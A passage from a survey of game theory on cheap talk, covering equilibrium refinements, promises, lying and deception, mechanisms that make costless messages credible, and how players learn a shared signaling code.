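A more serious weakness of the test, which Farrell acknowledged, is that in some games no equilibrium passes. The adviser with a bias of 0.12 is an example. In her better equilibrium, she says "high" when the state is above 0.26, and the receiver takes the action 0.63. If she instead says, "The state is above 0.593," a receiver who believes her takes the action 0.797, the middle of that range. A sender in state 0.593 wants 0.713, which is halfway between 0.63 and 0.797, so the senders who prefer the new response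 are exactly those above 0.593. The statement is therefore credible, and the equilibrium fails. Babbling, the only other equilibrium, also fails, because senders above 0.507 can credibly say so. Chen and colleagues report that whenever this model has more than one equilibrium, none passes.

Yet the new statement could not become a settled part of the language. Once senders above 0.593 use it, "high" comes to mean between 0.26 and 0.593, and the receiver lowers his answer to 0.427. Senders a little below 0.593 then start making the new claim too, and it stops being true. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* raises another difficulty by assuming that the receiver cannot end the conversation, which can make it harder for senders in different states to keep sending the same messages. Here, once the receiver believed that the state was above 0.593, some senders would tell him that it was above 0.704,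 and he would have the same reason to believe them.

### The sender with the lowest state

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which they call "no incentive to separate". It applies only to the sender in the lowest state, who must do at least as well as she would if the receiver knew her state. Since everyone knows that the sender is biased upwards, it seems natural that the receiver would believe her if she said she was in the lowest state.

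In the simple model, the sender in state 0 wants the action b. If the receiver identified her, he would choose 0, and she would miss her target by b. In equilibrium he chooses ℓ₁/2, the midpoint of the first interval. She prefers this as long as ℓ₁ is at most 4b. By the formula for ℓ₁, an equilibrium with N intervals fails the test when

(1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N > 4b, that is, when b < 1/(2N(N + 1)).

This is exactly the condition for an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals to exist, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. With a bias of 0.04, the sender in state 0 would get an action of 0.087 in the three-interval equilibrium. That is 0.047 from her target, so she would rather be identified, which would leave her 0.04 away. In the four-interval equilibrium she gets 0.005, which is only 0.035 away, so she would rather not be identified.

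Chen and colleagues prove the same result for every game that meets Crawford and Sobel's condition for comparing equilibria. Without that condition several equilibria may pass their test, but at least one always does, so the test avoids the weakness of Farrell's. It is also strictly weaker than Farrell's, because whenever an equilibrium fails it, senders in the lowest states have a credible neologism. Under babbling with a bias of 0.12, for instance, senders in states below 0.173 can credibly say that the state is below 0.173. Farrell's test can eliminate every equilibrium because it also counts claims that the state is high, such as "the state is above 0.593", which Chen and colleagues' test ignores.

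They support the idea with two small changes to the game. In one, there is a slight chance that the sender always reports the exact state, and a slight chance that the receiver takes every report literally. In the other, lying costs the sender a little. As the chances or the cost shrink to zero, equilibria in which higher states lead to higher messages, and higher messages to higher actions, approach equilibria that pass the test. A slight tendency towards honesty can therefore favour the most informative equilibrium even when it is too small to change anyone's payoffs noticeably. However, the result depends partly on requiring this ordering of states, messages and actions. Chen and colleagues find that without the requirement, in versions with finitely many states, messages and actions, a slight chance of honest and credulous players rules out no equilibria. Wolitzky considers it unclear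 how much either assumption could achieve alone.

The test also needs an obvious lowest state. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, considers senders who want a higher action than the receiver does in the lowest state and a lower one in the highest. Either extreme state could then count as the lowest, and in every equilibrium of some games, the sender in one of them would rather be identified. Gordon instead keeps an equilibrium if players who start near it and repeatedly best-respond to each other's last strategy return to it. If the game is symmetric around the middle state, this selects an equilibrium with one fewer interval than the maximum.

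### Finding a good equilibrium

Players can settle on the best equilibrium only if somebody can find it. In the simple model, a formula lists every equilibrium. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) study games with finitely many states and actions and no special structure in the payoffs. A babbling equilibrium is trivial to find in these games, but finding the equilibrium that is best for the sender, or that maximizes the sum of both players' payoffs, is NP-hard, even to within a certain constant amount or factor of the best. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

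Every message the sender uses must be her best one in each state where she uses it, and she cannot create a new belief in the receiver with a message he does not already know how to interpret. Babichenko and colleagues could adapt linear programming, a standard fast method, to solve the problem with either constraint alone, but the two together make it hard. A sender with commitment faces neither constraint, so linear programming finds her best reporting rule.

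Efficient algorithms can find the sender's best cheap talk equilibrium if the number of states is fixed, if the receiver has only two actions, or if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm exists for every fixed number of actions. The hard cases combine many states with many actions. In those cases, two players who fully understand a common language may still be unable to work out whether anything is worth saying.

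### Promises

People also talk about what they are going to do. Farrell and Rabin imagine Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Her message is *self-signalling*, which means that she wants Roberto to believe it if and only if it is true. It is also *self-committing*, which means that if she thinks he believes it, she does best to carry it out. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has neither property, because each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, and wants the other to cooperate whether or not they plan to cooperate themselves.

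In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which a promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. Artemis and Calliope each choose to hunt either stag, which takes two people, or rabbits. Each cell gives Artemis's payoff and then Calliope's.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

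Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so she keeps it. If Artemis instead plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because having the rabbits to herself earns her 8 instead of 7. She would therefore make the promise whatever she intended, and Aumann concludes that Calliope learns nothing from it. Calliope also needs strong evidence, because hunting stag is her better choice only if she thinks the chance that Artemis will do so is above 7/8.

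Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force, but suspect that talk would help the two women a good deal in coordinating on the stag. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that whether talk helps depends on when the speaker decides what to hunt. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, her promise to hunt stag is only an attempt to gain a point at Calliope's expense. If she decides after speaking, and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to promise to hunt stag and then do so.

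Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both views on 252 students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners for small sums of money. In each pair, one student could send a written note stating her intended action. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten.

| Game | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no note | 16% |
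| Stag hunt, note written before the sender chose her action | 86% |
| Stag hunt, note written after the sender chose her action | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, note written first | 2% |

When the note came first, 95% of senders promised to cooperate, and 94% of those kept their word. The result was similar with Aumann's payoffs and the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% promised to cooperate but only about a tenth of them did, so the students did not simply feel bound by what they had written.

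The order of note and action should make no difference in theory, since the receiver sees only the note. In the experiment it mattered a lot, as Farrell had suggested, but the evidence is thin because only six groups of six students played with the action first. Two of the groups cooperated almost always, two soon stopped cooperating, and two remained mixed. By Charness's strictest statistical test, their results did not differ significantly from those of students who had sent no notes. The 86% figure is also not typical of every such experiment. Talk helped far less in a similar game run by Clark, Kay and Sefton, in which both players could send messages. Charness reports that 42% of choices in that game were cooperative with messages, compared with 19% without.

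### A very slight preference for truth

Aumann's players do not mind breaking their word. In *Language, Meaning and Games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) assume instead that players care about payoffs first and prefer honesty only when two strategies give the same payoff. Both players send messages at the same time, hear each other, and then act. They agree on which actions would make each message honest. The language must include a precise message for each action and a message that is honest whatever the speaker does.

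In a large population, everybody might promise to hunt stag and then hunt rabbits. This is an equilibrium with ordinary cheap talk, but not with the slight preference for truth, because a player can announce rabbits instead, which is honest and cannot lower her payoff. Everybody could still honestly announce rabbits and hunt them. But nobody in that population promises stag, so a few newcomers can use the promise to recognise each other. They hunt stag together and earn 9, and they hunt rabbits with everyone else and earn at least 7, so they do better than the rest and spread.

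Demichelis and Weibull prove that in symmetric two-player coordination games, setting aside exceptional payoffs, a connected set of equilibria is evolutionarily stable if and only if it leads to the outcome that is best for both players. They attribute this to the players' common understanding of the language. When only one player speaks, the population settles on the equilibrium that player prefers. The theorem describes a population that plays the same game repeatedly, so a player can't use it to decide whether to trust a partner in a particular game. Some players may also keep lying even in a stable population. A preference for honesty that gives way to any gain in payoff can help players choose between equilibria, but it cannot stop a lie that raises the liar's payoff.

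### Lying and deceiving

A shared language lets us ask whether the sender is honest. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) splits this into two questions, whether a message is a lie and whether it is deceptive. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning is that the state is in some set, and the state is not in that set. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the receiver's belief after the deceptive message is a mixture of the belief he would have had after the other message and a belief that rules out the true state. We can identify a lie from the words and the facts alone, but to identify deception we need to know how the receiver interprets messages.

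A sender can lie without deceiving anyone, like the adviser who announced 0.81 in state 0.30 to a receiver who took it to mean "high". Sobel mentions sellers who exaggerate a product's quality and referees who overpraise a candidate, which misleads nobody if everyone discounts their claims correctly.

The adviser can also deceive with a true statement. Suppose her bias is 0.12, the state is 0, and the receiver would take any unexpected message to mean that the state is 0. She says that the state is between 0 and 0.26, and he chooses 0.13, close to the 0.12 she wants. She could have revealed the exact state but chose not to, so by Sobel's definition she has deceived him, even though his beliefs are correct given her strategy. Sobel notes that this kind of deception is possible only in equilibria that pass the test of Chen and colleagues, since in the others an adviser in the lowest state would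 rather reveal it. The equilibrium in which the receiver learns most on average is therefore also the one in which she can deceive him.

Payoffs do not determine whether the sender lies. Sobel shows that any equilibrium outcome in which the receiver's action varies can arise with a sender who lies, because we can always shuffle the messages. In Crawford and Sobel's game, every equilibrium outcome can also arise with a sender whose statements are all true, if sometimes vague. Even if both players know what the words mean and correctly predict each other's strategies, they may still be using the words in some other sense. For the sender's statements to be true, she must also follow ordinary usage, and in these games her payoffs give her no reason to prefer it to any other code the receiver understands.

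## Arrangements that make costless messages more credible

Even with a shared language, the adviser with a bias of 0.12 can say no more than "low" or "high" in equilibrium, and the receiver still loses 0.0352 on average. This limit comes from the structure of the game, in which a single adviser speaks once about one number to a receiver who never finds out whether she was right. Changing one of these conditions while keeping the same language can sometimes let her say much more.

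### Meeting again

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, asks when to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. A two-round version shows the reasoning. In each round, a fair coin sets the state to A or B, the sender reports it, and the receiver guesses and then sees the state. The receiver wins that round's stake if he guesses right. A friend wins whenever the receiver does, and an enemy wins the stake when the receiver guesses wrong.

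Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the sender is a friend, so he is inclined to believe her. If she is an enemy and he still trusts her in the last round, she lies and wins the whole stake. If he has already caught her in a lie, they are playing a zero-sum game, and she wins half the stake on average. Let the first stake be 1 and the second s. Lying in the first round gives an enemy 1 now and s/2 later, while telling the truth gives her nothing now and s later, so she tells the truth when s is more than 2. If s is 3, the receiver expects to win 2.8 over the two rounds, compared with 2 from guessing. The sender's accurate first report helps him but is no evidence that she is a friend, because an enemy would have made it too.

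If the receiver's initial belief that the sender is a friend is only 0.4, an enemy cannot always tell the truth in the first round. His belief would then stay at 0.4, too low for him to trust her in the last round. In equilibrium she tells the truth two times in three, so a true report raises his belief to 0.5, just enough for him to keep listening. Sobel says that an agent becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and at some point may benefit from using that credibility to deceive, or to "cash in".

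Reputation makes messages more credible only if the receiver learns the state afterwards and enough is at stake in the future. It can also silence honest people. A careful scientist with a surprising result may keep it to herself if reporting it would make others take her later findings less seriously.

Promises work in a similar way. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a patient player who announces what she will do and is either honest, meaning she keeps her word, or an opportunist. Each time she keeps a promise that others expected her to break, they become more confident that she is honest. There can therefore be only a limited number of periods in which an opportunist is very likely to break her word. But if the player makes announcements before she knows which actions will be possible, her reputation may fall on average even though she keeps every promise she can.

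### A second adviser

Suppose the receiver can consult two advisers who both know the state. One wants a lower action than the receiver does, and the other has the same upward bias of 0.12 as before. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), the advisers speak in turn and in public. The one who wants a lower action speaks first and names an action. The receiver takes it unless the other adviser then names one at least 0.24 higher, in which case the receiver takes the higher one.

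Suppose the state is 0.50 and the high adviser wants 0.62. If the low adviser says 0.50, the high adviser could overrule her with 0.74, but would gain nothing because 0.50 and 0.74 are equally far from 0.62. If the low adviser says 0.45, the high adviser can object with 0.69, which is much nearer to 0.62 than 0.45 is. The low adviser then ends up with 0.69 instead of 0.50. She tells the truth because the high adviser would punish an understatement, and she doesn't want to overstate.

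The threat stops working when the state is above 0.76, because the objecting adviser would have to name an action above 1, which the receiver would never take. In those states he learns only that the state is above 0.76, and he chooses 0.88. His average loss falls to 0.0012, about a thirtieth of what it was. The low adviser's bias can be of any size. The high adviser's can be anything below 1/2, though she would convey nothing on her own if it were 1/4 or more. Krishna and Morgan find no benefit from consulting both advisers if the one who speaks last has a bias of 1/2 or more.

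Advisers biased in the same direction are much less useful. Krishna and Morgan give an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. The receiver's loss is 0.0083 with the less biased adviser alone, and 0.0247 in the best ordinary equilibrium in which both advisers' messages matter. Krishna and Morgan prove that adding a more biased adviser never improves on the best ordinary equilibrium with the less biased one alone.

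When two advisers both want a higher action than the receiver does, it matters whether they report simultaneously or in sequence. If they report simultaneously and the receiver believes the lower report, neither gains by departing from the truth alone, because raising her report has no effect and lowering it moves the action further from what she wants. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that simultaneous reports always allow full revelation when the biases point in the same direction. But if the first adviser speaks publicly and says 0.51 when the state is 0.50, the second will say 0.51 as well. A second adviser therefore deters the first from exaggerating only if she would not go along with the exaggeration.

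### Two advisers and two subjects

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that with several senders and a multidimensional state, full revelation is generally possible however strongly the senders disagree with the receiver. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. The policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one, and spends the rest on healthcare. The left-wing analyst's report therefore affects only how the remaining money is split between the military and healthcare. She agrees with the policymaker about that split, so she has no reason to lie.

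The scheme is harder to sustain when spending can't be negative. Suppose education should get 60% of the budget and the military 30%. If the right-wing analyst says 80% for education and the other analyst truthfully says 30% for the military, the total is 110%. The policymaker knows that somebody has lied, but not who, so his response must leave neither analyst better off for having lied.

In this example he can spend everything on healthcare, which gives each analyst as little as possible of what they favour. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when biases are very large, full revelation requires such a policy to exist. If the feasible policies form a region with a smooth edge, such as a disc, no such policy exists unless the analysts are biased in exactly the same direction.

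The punishment is also hard to believe. A policymaker who heard figures adding up to 101% would be unlikely to stop funding both schools and the army. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore require that when two reports nearly agree, the receiver's belief stays close to them. Under that condition, two senders biased in different directions cannot achieve full revelation on a two-dimensional region with a smooth boundary, even if their biases are tiny. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, prove a more encouraging result for a different setting, where the receiver is unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases. If any fully revealing equilibrium exists there, one exists in which small deviations bring only small punishments.

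Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, reduced the idea to four states (left or right, up or down) and four matching actions. In the state left-down, the first sender's favourite action is right-up and the second sender's is right-down. Both rank left-down second. If the second sender truthfully says "down", the first can no longer get right-up, and he prefers left-down to right-down. If the first truthfully says "left", the second can no longer get right-down, and he prefers left-down to left-up.

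In the laboratory, receivers identified the state more often with two senders than with one. Senders who could speak only about their own dimension followed the equilibrium much more closely than senders who could recommend any of the four actions. The experimenters then removed one state, so that two reports could point to a state that did not exist. Receivers did not respond to such reports in the way that would have deterred lying, and senders followed the equilibrium less often. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, used a larger set of states and found that partial information was the norm and that senders exaggerated.

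### Senders who want the same thing in every state

Comparisons can also make a single sender's messages credible. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's seller could truthfully name the better of her two goods, because she benefited equally from the buyer's response to either answer. If she has n such goods and names the best one, the chance of a sale is n/(n + 1), or 10/11 for ten goods.

A sender who prefers one response to another can still communicate if the message recommending her preferred response is less reliable. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, describe a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is right for the country. Each is equally likely to be right. The think tank earns 1 if the lawmaker passes reform 1, 2 if he passes reform 2, and 0 if he does nothing. He will pass a reform only if he thinks it has at least a 3/4 chance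 of being right.

An honest think tank would not stay honest, because it would always earn more by recommending reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that is right, and a third of the time when reform 1 is right. A recommendation of reform 2 is then correct three times in four, and the lawmaker is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. If he passes it half the time, recommending reform 2 earns the think tank 1 on average, and recommending reform 1 earns it 1 for certain. The think tank therefore has no reason to change this pattern, and it earns more than the 0 it would get by saying nothing.

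Lipnowski and Ravid show that this method is general. Take any reporting rule under which even the least favourable message would earn the sender s, where s is at least her payoff from babbling. We can build a cheap talk equilibrium that gives her s by making the better messages less informative until each earns no more than s. Wolitzky's objection to Chakraborty and Harbaugh's results applies here too, since a slight private preference for one reform would upset the equilibrium.

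### Longer conversations

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that two people can achieve more by talking back and forth than with a single message, even if only the sender has private information. The receiver can help produce a random outcome that neither of them controls. Krishna and Morgan (2004) give an example with a bias of 0.1 in *The Art of Conversation*.

1. The sender says whether the state is below 0.2. If it is, the receiver takes the action 0.1 and the conversation ends.
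2. If it is not, both name a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment. They add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 9. Five of the nine possible remainders mean "go on" and four mean "stop". If either player picks at random, the other cannot change the odds.
3. After "go on", the sender says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the receiver takes 0.3 or 0.7. After "stop", he ignores anything more she says and takes 0.6.

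A sender in state 0.2 wants the action 0.3, and her loss is the squared distance from it. If she says the state is below 0.2, the receiver chooses 0.1 and she loses 0.04. If she says it is above 0.2, a lottery gives her a 5/9 chance of getting 0.3 and a 4/9 chance of a breakdown, after which the receiver chooses 0.6. Her average loss is then 4/9 × 0.09, which is also 0.04. The risk of a breakdown therefore deters senders in states below 0.2 from claiming to be above it. The receiver's average loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 in the best equilibrium in which the sender sends only one message. The sender could not run the lottery alone, because she would always announce the result she preferred.

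Repeated decisions help much more. *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2014) shows that a receiver who acts after every message can learn an unchanging state exactly in a finite number of rounds. The sender can make her later messages depend on his earlier actions, which gives him a reason to take early actions that she likes. Early messages can narrow the state down to a few widely separated possibilities. Once the receiver knows that the state is either 0.30 or 0.80, for example, a sender in state 0.30 with a bias of 0.12 wants an action of 0.42, so she gains nothing by claiming 0.80. This method does not work when the receiver makes only one decision.

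### Messages that may not arrive

Noise can improve communication by making an unwelcome admission less harmful to the sender. Suppose an adviser has a bias of 0.3, so she could convey nothing over a perfect channel. She can send a note meaning "high" or send nothing, and one note in seven gets lost.

When no note arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether the adviser kept silent or the note went missing. He answers silence with about 0.305 and a note with about 0.568. An adviser in state 0.137 wants 0.437, halfway between the two, so advisers in higher states send the note and those in lower states do not. If notes never went missing, silence would show that the state was below 0.137, and the receiver would answer it with 0.068. Advisers in states just below 0.137 would then send the note too, and it would no longer separate high states from low ones. When notes occasionally go missing, the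 receiver's average loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0700, and the adviser's falls by the same amount.

In *Noisy Talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) proved that in the simple model a small amount of noise can make both players better off for almost every bias. The benefit disappears if the adviser can send many copies of a note or ask whether it arrived, because silence would again be informative. Too much noise also removes the benefit, because most notes would then fail to arrive.

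Noise and longer conversations before a single decision can reduce the receiver's loss only so far. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation*, found that if the bias b is at most 1/2, no way of passing messages can reduce this loss below b(1 − b)/3, even with an impartial mediator who hears the sender in private and decides what to pass on.

| Bias | Receiver's loss, best equilibrium with one message | Lowest loss with any exchange of messages |
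|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |

With a bias of 0.12, the gain from elaborate protocols is too small to show at four decimal places. These protocols help most when the bias is large enough to make plain talk nearly useless, and even then they recover only part of the information.

### Fixing the rule in advance

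*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who can commit in advance to how she will report what she learns. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if he thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and his prior is 0.3. Without commitment, the prosecutor would always say "guilty", so the judge would ignore her and acquit.

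Suppose instead that the prosecutor must choose an investigation in advance and report whatever it finds. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to conviction 30% of the time. She does better with one that always finds against a guilty defendant and also finds against an innocent one three times in seven. It then finds against guilty defendants in 30% of all cases and against innocent ones in 0.7 × 3/7, or another 30%. A defendant it finds against is guilty with probability exactly 1/2, so the judge convicts. He convicts 60% of defendants although he knows that only 30% are guilty. The investigation doesn't help him, because he reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, just as he would by acquitting everybody.

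This is no longer cheap talk, because the message is binding. The example works only because the prosecutor can't report that a defendant is guilty after the investigation has cleared him, though she would like to. If she could bury the result, or repeat the investigation until she got the finding she wanted, the judge would have no reason to convict on her word. Similarly, if the think tank could commit to the same pattern of recommendations, the lawmaker could pass reform 2 every time it was recommended, and the think tank would earn 5/3 on average instead of 1. Without commitment, the lawmaker has to reject that recommendation half the time to keep the think tank from always making it.

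### When a lie has a price

Each lie may also slightly reduce the sender's payoff. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) mentions as sources of this loss audits with penalties, the work of falsifying figures, and an aversion to lying found in some experiments with people. In its version of the simple model, a sender in state t who claims that the state is r loses k(r − t)², where k scales the loss. The players' payoffs are otherwise the same.

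The receiver's discount, which never settled in the original game, can now settle because each further exaggeration costs the sender more than the last. Let r(t) be the claim that a sender in state t makes when the receiver can work out the state from it. If she claims to be in a slightly higher state, her gain from the higher action is proportional to 2b. Her extra lying cost is proportional to 2k(r − t) times r′, the rate at which claims rise with the state. In equilibrium the two must be equal, so

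r′(t) = b / (k(r(t) − t)).

Starting from r(0) = 0, the exaggeration r − t grows quickly and then levels off at about b/k. With k = 1 and the usual bias of b = 0.12, a sender in state 0.50 claims about 0.62, and the receiver subtracts 0.12 and acts on 0.50. If she said 0.50, he would think the state was 0.38. Because he expects her to exaggerate, she does so even though it is costly and deceives nobody.

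Claims cannot exceed 1, which limits how far senders in high states can exaggerate. With these numbers, senders in states below 0.834 make distinct claims, and all those above it claim 1. Kartik proves that no equilibrium in which higher states lead to higher claims can be fully revealing here, however large k is, although the group claiming 1 shrinks as k grows. Both players still gain from the cost of exaggerating. The receiver's average loss falls from 0.0352 to 0.0004, and the sender's falls from 0.0496 to 0.0269, including about 0.012 for that cost.

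Lying costs also affect whether the receiver should ask for advice or hand over the decision. If the adviser with a bias of 0.12 made the decision herself, the receiver would lose 0.0144, which is less than under cheap talk but far more than when k = 1. Kartik finds that advice is better than delegation whenever k is at least 1/4 and the bias is below 3/16.

If k is very small, every sender claims 1, so the claim conveys nothing. For a bias of 0.12, this is possible when k is at most 0.0143. Senders can still convey information through costless remarks that accompany the claim. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, imagines a sales agent who hands in a formal forecast and adds, "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual." Such remarks can reveal whether the state is below or above 0.26, as in the original game. But in his analysis, however small the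 cost of misreporting, babbling is no longer an equilibrium if an informative one exists. This is because a sender in state 0 can report 0 for free and would rather be identified, as in Chen and colleagues' test.

### What a lie earns and what the receiver can compare

Reputation and lying costs still leave the receiver with a single report, but they make a false one less profitable by reducing future trust or penalizing the lie directly. Noise and the lottery do the same by changing the action that follows an exaggerated claim. A second adviser, a second subject or a choice between several goods instead lets the receiver compare a claim with another report or with another claim the sender could have made. Reputation also requires some checking, because a lie cannot damage a sender's name if nobody ever learns the state. Commitment belongs in neither group because it prevents the sender from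 choosing her message after seeing the facts.

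## Learning a shared code when interests agree

Players who want the same thing have no reason to lie, so they don't need reputations, lying costs or second advisers, but they still need a shared code. Lewis identified which codes are equilibria when the symbols have no prior meaning, but two players who cannot confer beforehand must find a way to settle on one. Computer scientists use the term *emergent communication* for a code that agents develop during training from initially meaningless symbols.

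### Two players and four urns

Brian Skyrms had the players of Lewis's game learn by simple reinforcement. Each player chooses an option with probability proportional to the reward that option has brought so far, which is equivalent to drawing balls from urns. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still uses this rule.

In the two-state game, the sender has one urn for each state, with balls marked x and y. The receiver has one urn for each message, with balls marked A and B. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the message marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that message and takes the action marked on it. If the action matches the state, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. If not, they just put the balls back.

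| Wins so far | Sender's urn for A | Sender's urn for B | Receiver's urn for x | Receiver's urn for y | Chance of winning next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 x, 1 y | 1 x, 1 y | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 0.500 |
| x in state A | 2 x, 1 y | 1 x, 1 y | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 0.514 |
| x in state A, then y in state B | 2 x, 1 y | 1 x, 2 y | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 2 B | 0.556 |
| x in state A, then x in state B | 2 x, 1 y | 2 x, 1 y | 2 A, 2 B | 1 A, 1 B | 0.500 |

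The first win barely improves the players' chances, but it makes a further win that fits the emerging code (x for A, y for B) about twice as likely as one that goes against it. If the next win does go against the code, as in the last row, the sender sends x two times in three whatever the state, and the receiver again learns nothing.

Such setbacks do not last. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that the share of rounds won approaches 100% with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. The proof relies on a measure of how far the players have moved towards one code. In terms of ball counts, it is the number of x balls in the sender's urn for A times the number of y balls in its urn for B, minus the product of the other two counts. It equals 0, 1, 3 and 0 in the four rows of the table. Zero means that the messages carry no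 information, and the sign shows which code the players are leaning towards. The proof uses shares of the balls instead of counts, and shows that whenever the measure differs from zero, play on average pushes it further away. Babbling is an equilibrium here, but random draws keep moving play away from it and nothing brings play back.

Unequal starting urns change how likely the players are to settle on each of the two codes, but the players still succeed eventually. The theorem describes the long run, and progress can be slow because the players learn nothing from a lost round and each new ball matters less as the urns fill up.

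### Why larger codes stall

The guarantee does not hold with more than two states. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports that simulated players using simple reinforcement miss the perfect code in about 9% of runs with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight. In similar simulations in *Evolution of Coding in Signaling Games*, a run fails if the players win less than 80% of rounds at the end. With eight states, this rule counts some imperfect codes as successes, since a code that confuses only two states wins 87.5% of the time.

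The failed runs end in *partial pooling*, where the messages distinguish some states but not others. In the three-state example from Lewis's game, red stands for states 1 and 2, and green and blue both stand for state 3.

If the sender alone starts using blue for state 2, the receiver still answers it with act 3, and the pair wins half its rounds instead of two-thirds. The receiver cannot gain by changing first either, because blue has so far meant state 3, and answering it with act 2 would lose rounds that he now wins. The code could improve if blue were not already a synonym for green. If blue were unused, a pair that began using it for state 2 would win every round together and lose nothing with other partners, provided that those partners always answered red with act 1. With two states, the pair cannot get stuck in this way, because merging the states leaves no third state for the spare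 signal to duplicate.

*Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2010) examines partial pooling in the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. With three states, about 4.7% of randomly chosen starting populations ended in partial pooling, and the paper checks that they had settled there and were not just moving very slowly. The result also bears on learners, because *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* describes the replicator dynamics as a limiting case of reinforcement learning.

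Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, worked out in general which imperfect codes can trap a population. According to Pawlowitsch's 2006 working paper, one signal in such a code may stand for several events, or several signals for one event. But two signals cannot both stand for the same two events, and no signal can go unused while there is an event that the receiver never infers.

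Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (*Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, 2011) proved a matching result for urn players with any number of states and signals. The expected payoff rises on average and converges, but play has some chance of settling on any code with ambiguities of the permitted kind. One code they illustrate is 80% as effective as a perfect code. When the states are equally likely, such a code's success rate is the number of separate groups of connected states and signals divided by the number of states. The three-state example has two groups, so it succeeds 2/3 of the time. An imperfect code for four states and four signals succeeds either 3/4 or 1/2 of the time.

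Unequal odds can stop a code from forming even with two states. Suppose state A occurs 80% of the time. A receiver who always takes action A wins 80% of rounds. He gains by switching to B after a message y only if the sender is more than four times as likely to send y in state B as in state A, so a weak pattern like those that get the urn players started is not worth following. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues report in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that many starting populations end with receivers who always choose the act for the more likely state. In *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups of people quickly developed codes for the basic game, but did so less often when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

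Random mistakes can help a population avoid getting stuck in partial pooling. Huttegger and colleagues added *mutation* to the replicator dynamics, so that a small share of each generation takes up a strategy at random. With three states, mutation leaves a resting point near each family of partial pooling equilibria, but *Some dynamics of signaling games* reports that this point is unstable at every mutation rate. In simulations described in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, populations got stuck less often when children sometimes miscopied their parents' signals.

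### Two agents that must change together

A pair in partial pooling can escape if sender and receiver change at the same time. If each independently tries the necessary move in one round out of 20, they will try it together in only one out of 400. Two agents with no code at all face the same *joint exploration problem*, because neither sending informative messages nor responding to messages helps until the other agent does its part. The problem gets worse as the number of possible codes grows.

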